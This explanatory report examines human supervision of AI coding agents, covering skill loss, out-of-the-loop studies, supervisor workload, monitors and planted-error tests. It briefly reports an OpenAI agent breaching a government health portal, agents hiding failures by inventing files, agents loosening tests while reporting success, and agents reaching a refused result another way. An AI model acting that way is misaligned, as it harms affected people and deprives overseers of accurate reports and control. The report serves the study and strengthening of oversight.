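| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach of an Australian government health portal by reviewing billions of past agent runs from training and evaluation. No alarm had gone off at the agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also criticised OpenAI for taking so long to report it.

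Better detection could have shortened only the first 54 days. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the agency, and its email went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The case shows that a company with expert staff and full records can take weeks to notice a failure. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so we can't infer from this case how often ordinary agents do such things.

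On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents from its own tests, the earliest of which happened in April. Anthropic may have been investigating for some of the three or more months in between, so the interval doesn't show how long it took to notice the incidents.

People usually notice when an agent crashes or spends too much, but they may not notice when it does something it shouldn't and still finishes its task, because everything still works. The web shop would need alarms for particular actions, such as an agent editing a test or contacting an unfamiliar server, and someone to read them the same day. It would also need to keep records of old runs, so that someone can check for problems that happened before there was an alarm for them.

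### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who have only been monitoring an automated process take over more slowly and perform worse than people who were controlling it themselves. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, explains it as a loss of situation awareness, which is perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next.

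Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this explanation in a 1995 experiment in which participants solved navigation problems for a car. Some participants decided alone. Others used an expert system, a program that recommends decisions by applying rules, and had varying degrees of control, down to only watching the system decide. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

People who had only watched took longer to decide after the failure. They had perceived the information on the display about as well as the others but understood less of what it meant. People who had kept some control lost less of this understanding. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively receiving information. A supervisor watching an agent's log could have the same difficulty, knowing which file the agent just changed but not why.

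*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a later experiment that compared ten ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. Each student played four ten-minute rounds. In two of them, the automation failed three times, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the screen froze at random moments while the student answered questions about what was going on.

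In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) found that students dealt with more boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people recovered less well if the computer had been carrying out the task for them. Programmers divide the work with the computer in the same way when they set a goal and let an agent write the code.

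The evidence for any one arrangement is thin, because the 30 students played four rounds each across ten arrangements, or about 12 rounds per arrangement. The students also didn't have to find the cause of the failure, whereas a programmer would. Still, other experiments had broadly similar results. In a meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Manzey and Li, summarised in slides published by the National Academies, situation awareness fell as the degree of automation rose.

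Endsley calls the general pattern the automation conundrum. The more tasks people automate, and the more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its supervisors are to know what they need to and be able to take over. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), she cites a count of 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand the automation. The count can't show whether automation made flying more dangerous overall, because it leaves out the accidents that automation prevented.

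People are also poor judges of their own situation awareness. Endsley describes a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their awareness corresponded very weakly to their measured awareness. By contrast, people who rated their understanding lower in the two programming experiments also did worse, but they were judging code they had just finished. Someone monitoring a live system may not know what has changed since they last looked.

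A supervisor who goes to lunch isn't monitoring the agent, so she may return with less awareness than the people in these experiments had. But she can read the record of the run and ask an agent to explain it. She has time to do both if the run has stopped and nothing is live, unlike a pilot in flight or a programmer whose shop is charging customers twice.

A programmer may also have to take over from the agent days after she last looked at the code. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students programmed with AI help and 26 without. In a quiz two days later, 12 of the 29 could not recall a single line of their own program, compared with one of the 26. Recall is a crude measure because programmers can look up a forgotten line, but the group without AI also did better on the rest of the quiz.

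### Skills people never learn

Even a programmer who knows exactly what state the system is in may be unable to repair it, because she has lost the skill or never learned it. It probably also matters whether the AI only assisted her or did the whole task, but most experiments so far have studied newcomers with an AI assistant.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested how well developers learn something new when an AI helps. The 52 participants, mostly professional or freelance developers, used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio.

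Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a full solution. The others had instructions and examples but no AI. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz about Trio, without using AI. It tested whether they could find errors, read code and explain the ideas behind the library.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15% of the total, though the paper gives the difference as 17%. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone. These questions are the closest to what someone has to do when taking over from an agent.

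The AI didn't make people reliably faster on average, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had AI into six groups by how they used it.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| They asked questions in the first task, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
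| They had it find or check for errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| They asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| They asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| It wrote the code, then they asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who delegated everything finished 2.5 minutes sooner than those who asked only about concepts, but scored 26 percentage points lower. This is weak evidence that delegation caused the difference, because people chose their own approach and the groups were tiny. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers.

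Shen and Tamkin also told participants to work as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to learn, and quizzed them immediately afterward. A developer who uses a library for months may catch up. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, since people don't even have to write questions. That seems likely, but their experiment used only a chat assistant. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

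*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, also suggests that performance with AI is a bad guide to performance without it. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Weaker players may have asked for help more often, so the AI may not have caused the whole gap. Either way, a manager who judged them by their work with AI would have overestimated how well they could work without it.

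Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) considered learning with AI shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. One said that what AI teaches is "much more forgettable" than a lesson learned from a mistake. Some had made rules for themselves, such as never using a function without understanding why it was needed. In 12 of the 13 interviews, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something. This saves the seniors time, but they may learn less about what the juniors don't know.

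The harm seems to vary between people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025 and looked for a pattern in their practice records that suggests AI use. Users who showed the pattern more strongly tended to improve more slowly, except for those who had qualified for elite contests. Some people apparently use AI to replace practice and others use it to practise better, although the two groups may also have differed in talent and ambition. Both groups can produce the same work with AI, so telling them apart requires a test without it.

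### Skills people lose

Experienced programmers may now get less practice at some of the skills they need to take over from an agent. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers rated how often they did 26 things when programming with and without AI. They reported that with AI they less often searched documentation, discussed problems with colleagues or stepped through code line by line in a debugger, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs, and solving hard problems independently, about as often with AI as without it. If these reports are accurate, developers still practise much of what a takeover requires, but they may not notice how much of the work the AI now does.

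In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń and colleagues measured skill more directly by studying doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. These doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done in the three months after.

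| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations each, so the drop can't be a failure to learn. They may have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less carefully without them.

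The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the decline. The patients may have differed between the two periods. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have found fewer adenomas. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than before it arrived. If the AI helped at all, some other change was probably lowering the detection rate too, or the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for.

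Three months is also a surprisingly short time to lose a skill practised thousands of times, so the doctors might instead have changed a habit that they could quickly change back. The study didn't test this, and it didn't show that doctors missed more cancers.

The AI in the Polish study only assisted the doctors, who still moved the camera and looked at the screen. Using an autopilot is more like delegating work to an agent, because the autopilot flies the plane while the pilots monitor it. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use.

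The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the plane by hand was mostly intact, even if they said they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with the reasoning that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where the plane was without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

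The study had no measurements from earlier in the pilots' careers, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. But if programmers are similar, someone who hasn't written code for months might still write a correct loop easily, yet struggle to work out why payments are failing. Being able to write the loop could then reassure them while they lose the diagnostic skill they need to take over from the agent.

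None of these studies measured what happens to experienced programmers who delegate entire tasks for months. Full delegation removes more practice than assistance does, so it could harm their skills more. But they might keep their skills by spending the time they save on difficult problems that agents can't solve.

### What Anthropic's engineers say

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about these problems. It also interviewed 53 staff, and published the results that December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Staff said they used Claude for about 60% of their work, but more than half thought they could fully delegate at most a fifth of it.

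Some worried that they were losing their technical skills. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", because people need coding skills to supervise Claude, but relying on Claude may weaken those skills. Bainbridge similarly argued that operators lost the skills they needed when a machine failed, but programmers need theirs every time they review an agent's work.

One engineer in Anthropic's survey worried less about being unable to code alone than about being unable to use AI safely for important tasks. Others sometimes solved problems themselves to stay sharp, even when they knew Claude could do it. The survey can't show whether this works or whether anyone's skills had declined, because Anthropic asked people for their impressions and didn't test their skills. Anthropic also ran the survey before its staff handed most of their coding to AI.

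Mitchell and colleagues go further, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn that because companies often train models on people's feedback, poor oversight today could make future agents worse. The evidence from pilots and doctors makes a decline in overseers' skill plausible, but it is too limited to show that overseeing agents inevitably causes it.

### Which skills can people let go?

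Some of Anthropic's engineers were not worried about getting rusty. One said the fear makes sense only if programming will someday return to the way it was before AI, and thought this unlikely. Preserving an old skill also takes time that could be spent learning a more useful one.

This is a good argument for letting some skills lapse. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz, partly because an AI query or a web search can easily correct errors in syntax (the exact way a command must be written). A programmer who forgets the syntax for formatting a date will find out as soon as the program fails to run, and can look it up in a minute.

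Letting a skill lapse is riskier when people need it to notice errors. A programmer who can no longer follow a payment from the checkout page to the provider can miss a double charge without knowing it. The same risk applies to the skill of judging which explanation of a failure fits the evidence. She can't easily look up either skill during an emergency, because she first has to know what to ask.

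For many ordinary faults, the best response will probably be to have another agent take over. Agents can already diagnose some failures much faster than people can, as they did with Anthropic's crashing training jobs. But the second agent may repeat the first one's misunderstanding, and someone still has to decide whether its repair is safe to release. The shop would also have no backup if the fault began during an outage at the AI provider.

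Neglecting a skill is riskier for newcomers than for experts, because someone who once knew how to trace a payment can usually relearn it faster than someone who never knew can learn it.

### Four ways to prepare

Companies can have people regularly work without AI, train newcomers in simulations, rehearse takeovers, and make an agent's work easy to stop and undo. These remedies help with different parts of a takeover.

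| Remedy | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular work without AI | Keeping or learning a skill | It is slow, and people may use AI anyway |
| Simulations for trainees | Learning to handle rare failures | Invented failures are simpler than real ones |
| Rehearsed takeovers | Working out the state of a system under pressure | People know that something is about to fail |
| Stopping and undoing a run | Limiting the damage while people investigate | Some actions can't be undone |

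**Regular work without AI** is the most direct way to preserve a skill. Airlines face the same choice, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. If the programmer worked without AI for one afternoon every two weeks, that would take up about 5% of her working time. The shop would lose less than that, because she would still get some work done.

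Judging by the pilots, she should spend those afternoons diagnosing faults, because writing familiar code by hand would mostly exercise a skill that lasts even without practice. She could take a real bug report, trace the cause herself, and compare her answer with an agent's.

Such a rule may be hard to enforce. In an early pilot study by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. These were paid online participants with nothing to gain from practising. Employees who want to keep a skill may be more disciplined, but they would also be tempted to use AI when facing a deadline.

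**Simulations** can give trainees experience they no longer get from ordinary work. Employers including the consulting firm Deloitte use them. A simulation can present ten rare failures in a week, and because the instructor knows the cause of each, the trainee learns immediately whether her diagnosis was right.

Sankaranarayanan's experiment, in which novices lost access to the AI and had to repair their apps, was similar to such an exercise. His observations also suggest that trainees should learn to question the AI. The people who managed the repair after using it freely had done so, treating it as a consultant rather than a contractor who simply delivered the work. But an instructor can simulate only the failures somebody has thought of, and trainees may learn the exercises without learning how to approach a new fault.

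**Rehearsing a takeover** on the company's own system also teaches people where its records are and what they can switch off. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune, in which engineers talk through how they would handle an outage, often one that has happened. The exercise takes little preparation and can't harm customers.

At the web shop, a colleague could interrupt an agent halfway through a change to a copy of the payment service. The programmer would get only the agent's record and the broken copy, and would have to say what the agent had finished, what was still running and whether it was safe to continue. She could do this once with another agent's help and once without. If she needs ten minutes with help and can't do it without, the shop knows how much it depends on its AI provider.

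People in a rehearsal expect a failure, so they are likely to notice it sooner than they would on an ordinary day. Rehearsals are therefore better practice for understanding and repairing a fault than for noticing one. I found no controlled experiment on how much rehearsals help people take over from AI agents, but the experience of airlines and software companies makes them worth trying.

**Stopping and undoing a run** gives people time to understand what happened. HFES's *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-page guide from a professional society for human factors research, recommends giving AI systems a safe fallback state. For the payment service, this might be a setting that attempts payment once per order and holds any order whose payment is uncertain. The programmer could switch to it before she knew what was wrong.

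This remedy requires the least skill during a failure, so I would introduce it first. But somebody has to design the fallback in advance, and stopping the agent isn't always safe. If it stops after moving 40,000 of 100,000 customer records to a new database, the shop may not work properly with either the old database or the new one. The agent should therefore make such changes in small steps that each leave the system working.

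Undoing a change can also cause harm. On Monday morning, the programmer could restore the shop's database to its state on Friday evening, but this would delete every order placed over the weekend. Restoring only Friday's code would keep the orders and stop new double charges. She would still have to find and refund the 600 customers the shop had already charged twice, which requires knowing how the shop records payments.

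## Dividing supervision among people and testing that it works

Answering prompts, reviewing changes, studying the code and practising takeovers all take time from the same few people. Before the web shop's staff start more agents, they need to know how many agents one person can supervise and whether that supervision catches any mistakes.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Researchers asked this question about robots two decades ago. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, compared how long a robot can work well on its own with how long a person needs to attend to it before it can go on. The number of robots one person can keep busy is called fan-out:

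fan-out = time alone / attention time + 1

If an agent works alone for 40 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, the supervisor can attend to four others in the meantime, so the fan-out is 5. If it needs 25 minutes instead, the fan-out is 2.6. She can then handle two agents easily, but with three, each would wait 10 minutes for her in every round.

The attention time depends partly on the supervisor. If she spends 10 minutes skimming a change that would take 25 to understand, her fan-out nearly doubles, but the formula doesn't account for what she missed. If Osmani gave each of his ten agents 10 minutes at a time, each would have to work alone for 90 minutes.

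The formula also leaves out the time it takes to switch between agents. If the supervisor needs 5 minutes to remember what an agent was doing, the fan-out falls from 5 to 3.7. Fatigue would also lower the fan-out if it made her slower, but she may instead keep to her 10 minutes and notice less.

Agents also don't neatly take turns needing help. When Mary Cummings and colleagues applied the formula to drones, they added the time a drone waits because its operator is busy or hasn't noticed it needs help. The table uses a standard queueing model in which the 40 and 10 minutes are averages and individual times vary at random.

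| Agents | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for her attention | Requests handled per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 5 min | 3.3 |
| 5 | 80% | 12 min | 4.8 |
| 10 | 99% | 51 min | 6.0 |

Going from five agents to ten gets only 24% more work done, while the wait grows fourfold and her free time disappears. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of systems with several agents. Waiting does little harm if the agent has stopped, but a warning about double charges shouldn't wait 51 minutes. The shop therefore needs to let her handle urgent requests first, or give her fewer agents than the formula allows.

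### What supervision does to a working day

Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August 2026 the agents employees directed ran for six hours for every hour the employees worked. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that the company assumed a 40-hour week for people and added up the running time of all agents and their helper agents. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that agents did six times as much useful work.

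*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. Either slow replies or too many agents for one person could produce that figure. Someone with a single agent would reach it by spending four minutes on each reply to a one-minute run. With the 40-minute runs and 10-minute replies in the earlier example, it would take about 20 agents.

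A better sign of overload is the amount of text. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees respond with what the company calls meta-work, such as building tools that show what agents are doing and monitoring their progress. It grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

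These percentages are shares of sessions with Claude, so the 22% for meta-work isn't a share of employees' working time. Some meta-work may also save attention later, such as building one page that replaces twenty separate logs. But in an April survey reported by Inc. Russia, 20% of the staff said their work had shifted from doing tasks to managing several copies of Claude. One engineer compared this to looking after children who each have their own questions and expect equal attention.

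The median Anthropic employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of this to the company's growth, but the increase was 16% even among technical staff who don't manage anyone. Anthropic develops the agents and encourages their use, and Diario TI notes that the company warns against applying its results to other employers.

A survey of 6,000 office workers covered AI tools in general, not just agents. Respondents in the United States, Britain and Australia said that AI saved them 11 hours a week, according to Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026). They also reported spending 6.4 hours a week supplying AI with background, supervising it and correcting its mistakes, according to *Botsitting*, an AI-assisted blog post by rawveg. The survey's term for this work is botsitting, defined as "the largely unrecognized, unbudgeted,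 and untracked labor of making AI usable".

If the 11 hours don't already allow for botsitting, the net saving is 4.6 hours. The hours saved and the hours spent botsitting are both people's own estimates, and they probably didn't time either. Glean sells workplace AI and blames much of the lost time on AI that lacks background about the company using it, which is the problem its products are meant to solve.

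Supervision may also be more tiring than other work with AI. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, a March 2026 Harvard Business Review article by researchers at Boston Consulting Group, surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. About 14% of those who used AI reported mental fatigue from using or overseeing more of it than they could handle. People whose AI work needed a lot of oversight reported about 12% more mental fatigue than people whose work needed little. Those who used AI to get rid of repetitive tasks reported less burnout. The survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue, since people with demanding jobs may have more to oversee.

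### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that delegating work to agents gives supervisors less practice at looking for evidence, considering other explanations and doubting what they read, all of which they need to do when supervising. Their position paper draws on studies of older automation and of chatbots, but contains no experiment with people who oversee agents.

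They also fear a feedback loop. Suppose an agent finishes the login fix and could report either that all the tests pass, or that they all pass but it loosened two of them. A tired supervisor approves the first report and sends the second back. If the model's developer treats approvals as a sign of good work, training will favour the first kind of report, and later supervisors will have even less reason to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval as a substitute for correct work.

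An agent might also learn which failures people rarely notice. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures from their users by inventing files or using other sources in place of ones they couldn't open.

The strength of the loop depends on how companies train their models. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in agents to training in which a program checks the result, for example by running code. A tired supervisor has no influence on such a check. The loop is more plausible for work that only people can judge, such as legal advice or the wording of a summary. Mitchell and colleagues don't identify a product in which the loop has occurred.

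They answer three objections. One is that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks people to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are improving faster than researchers can study the effects. Their reply is a good reason not to wait for adaptation, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Part of their evidence is also people's own accounts of losing focus.

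Others expect better explanations and records to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that people may trust a wrong explanation and that no screen design can give a supervisor more time or relevant expertise. The experiments on inaccurate comments and required explanations support the first point.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI, which reliably does what people want, won't need human oversight. The reply is that nobody has yet demonstrated such a system, and that training on people's preferences won't produce one if people prefer confident, agreeable answers. Better agents may still need much less supervision for ordinary tasks.

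### Friction, breaks and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues suggest slowing a supervisor down by having her write her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change her mind. This could help with the retry rule, because she would have to think about double charges before reading that the tests passed. But if the software asked such questions about every command, she would soon answer them as automatically as she answers permission prompts. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

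They recommend training supervisors to notice when their attention is slipping. That may help a little, but people judge their own situation awareness poorly, so scheduled breaks seem safer than relying on a tired person to ask for one. Supervisors can also rotate between tasks, or alternate between doing the same task with and without AI, which would give them practice as well as a change.

Each change of supervisor takes time. Process operators used to arrive early to learn what state the plant was in, and someone who takes over five agents needs to learn the state of each one. At 5 minutes per agent, one handover takes 25 minutes. The shop could shorten handovers by scheduling them for when most runs have finished.

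### Who should supervise what

The simplest division gives every agent one supervisor, so that everyone knows who has to respond. Adding a second approver may add little safety. If two reviewers each independently catch half of all defects, together they catch 75%. But if each relaxes because the other is also looking, and catches only 30%, together they catch 51%, barely more than the 50% that one careful reviewer would catch alone. Giving them different jobs would help. For a change to payments, one could check what happens to the money and the other could check whether the agent stayed within its task.

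Mitchell and colleagues also want the supervisor to be someone who doesn't benefit when the work is approved. A programmer who promised a feature by Friday has a reason to approve it by then. A small company can't hire a separate supervisor, but two programmers can approve each other's high-risk changes, as long as their manager doesn't judge them by how many changes they ship.

Anthropic uses software for most of the supervision. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system flags transcripts, and only about one in 2,000 of those reaches a person. If each case takes an hour, the 50 that reach a person each week would occupy little more than one full-time employee.

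Such a company could test whether the software picks the right cases by mixing a few unmarked, randomly chosen transcripts into the reviewers' weekly batch. If reviewers found serious problems in these, the software would be missing many more.

However supervision is divided, it also needs experienced people, and companies usually develop them from the beginners they hire. At Anthropic, the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Diario TI cautions that the study doesn't prove AI caused the drop. Even so, if other companies do the same, fewer people in ten years may have learned the work before supervising it, as Bainbridge feared for industrial plants.

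### Responsibility without the means to exercise it

A company can name a supervisor for every agent without giving that person a real chance to prevent harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. The person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Suppose the shop gives the programmer ten agents and expects her to answer every request within five minutes. When customers complain about double charges, the record shows that she approved the third payment attempt, but not that nine other requests were waiting or that nobody had told her about the checkout page's time limit.

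Reliable agents can make a supervisor's position worse. A Drexel University professor quoted by Inc. Russia describes employees who learn over months that checking the AI's work rarely changes the result. When the AI does make a mistake, their employer still expects them to step in and take responsibility for it.

A supervisor can take real responsibility for an agent only if she has enough time, the relevant information, the knowledge to judge it and the power to stop the agent. She also has to be able to stop it without being punished for a false alarm. If her employer can't provide these conditions, the manager who decided how many agents to run should be held responsible for the result.

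Sometimes nobody in the company has the power to stop every agent involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs all the agents from those in which agents from several organisations interact. If the shop's ordering agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, the programmer can stop only the shop's agent. The shop would need to agree with the supplier on who can halt a transaction and how to reverse it.

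### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for signs that it isn't working properly;
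- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Together, the two articles describe most of what a supervisor needs to be responsible in more than name.

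These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them with a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts.

An agent that repairs a web shop's login code normally wouldn't count as high-risk. The shop would have to look at the rules again if it used an agent to rank job applicants.

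Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that a supervisor must catch. A person can understand automation bias and still follow a wrong recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance rules list what supervisors must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can. To find out whether its own supervisors can, an organisation has to test them.

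### Planting errors to test supervisors

Airports already test baggage screeners during ordinary work. Software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the software reveals that the threat was fake. The airport learns how many of these threats its screeners catch, and the screeners get feedback that real bombs are too rare to provide.

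The fictional threats also make targets less rare, which may help by itself. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

Mitchell and colleagues propose the same kind of test for people who oversee agents. An organisation would plant known errors in agents' work and could give anyone who missed one a break, a different task or more training. They don't report results from such a test, so the best design is still uncertain.

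The review team that has 6 hours a day for reviews could plant one serious error every working day. For example, a planted change to the payment code might create a new order key when a payment is attempted a second time, so that a customer could pay twice. At 20 minutes per review, this would take about 6% of the team's review time. The software must block the planted change from being merged whatever the reviewer decides, and tell the reviewer that it was planted immediately after the decision.

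If a team catches 14 of 20 planted errors in a month, its catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. A fall to 60% the next month could easily be chance. If the team still had a 70% catch rate after five months and 100 planted errors, the interval would narrow to roughly 60–79%. A small team can therefore discover that its reviews catch almost nothing, but will struggle to detect a gradual decline.

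The test also gives an estimate of how many real defects reviewers missed. Suppose they found 7 real defects in the same month. If they catch 70% of real defects too, there were about 10, and 3 probably reached customers. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Copying errors from past incidents is a good start, but reviewers may come to recognise them. The copies also can't include kinds of defect that the team has never found.

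Agents need tests as well. An organisation can delete a file, ask an agent to summarise it, and see whether the agent reports that the file is missing or invents a summary. Reviewers can also compare an agent's account of a run with the raw record of its actions.

### A record of who intervened and why

A record of interventions adds to the results of planted-error tests by showing what people do with real work. Each entry should name the person, the action they stopped or changed, the evidence they looked at, their reason and what happened next. An entry for the payment service might read: "I stopped the third attempt because three attempts take 20 seconds and the checkout page waits 15 seconds. The agent kept two attempts."

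If one person makes nearly all the interventions, the shop has little supervision when that person is away. If five log entries give the same reason for intervening, the team can turn that reason into an automatic check. If a supervisor refused an action and the agent got the same result another way, the refusal had no effect.

The team should also record how long each review took, how large the change was and whether the reviewer asked for more information. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use such data to monitor their staff, and that people may start trying to improve their figures instead of reviewing well. A reviewer whose bonus depends on how often they intervene will soon start refusing harmless changes. It would be safer to show individual results only to the reviewer concerned and give managers the totals.

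People outside the team can check whether it tests itself honestly. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems, partly to verify its safety practices. A web shop could simply have a colleague from another team choose the planted errors.

### When an approval step has become empty

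An approval step serves no purpose if software could press the button instead and nothing would change. The clearest evidence of this is that reviewers refuse deliberately planted errors no more often than ordinary changes. For example, a reviewer who refuses 3% of both isn't telling them apart, whereas refusing 70% of the planted errors would show that they were. Other signs are weaker evidence because each can have a harmless explanation.

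| Sign | Harmless explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Large changes take no longer to review than small ones | The large ones consist mostly of renamed files | Compare changes of similar difficulty |
| Reviews get shorter and refusals rarer | The agents have improved | See whether people still catch planted errors |
| Nobody asks questions, even about payments | The record already answers them | Ask a reviewer to explain a recent approval |
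| Refusals don't change what happens | Someone with more knowledge overruled them | Read the reasons in the record |

The team also has to count the errors that people catch and the automatic checks would miss. People can catch real errors and still add almost nothing to those checks. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers, the software would have caught all but six of the commands that people refused.

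If reviewers miss the planted errors, the team can give them fewer changes and more time, then repeat the test. If they still miss the errors, the team should remove the review step and rely on a safeguard that works, such as blocking the action or making it easy to undo. Keeping an ineffective review is worse than having none, because a colleague who sees the programmer's name next to "approved" may decide not to check the payment code herself.
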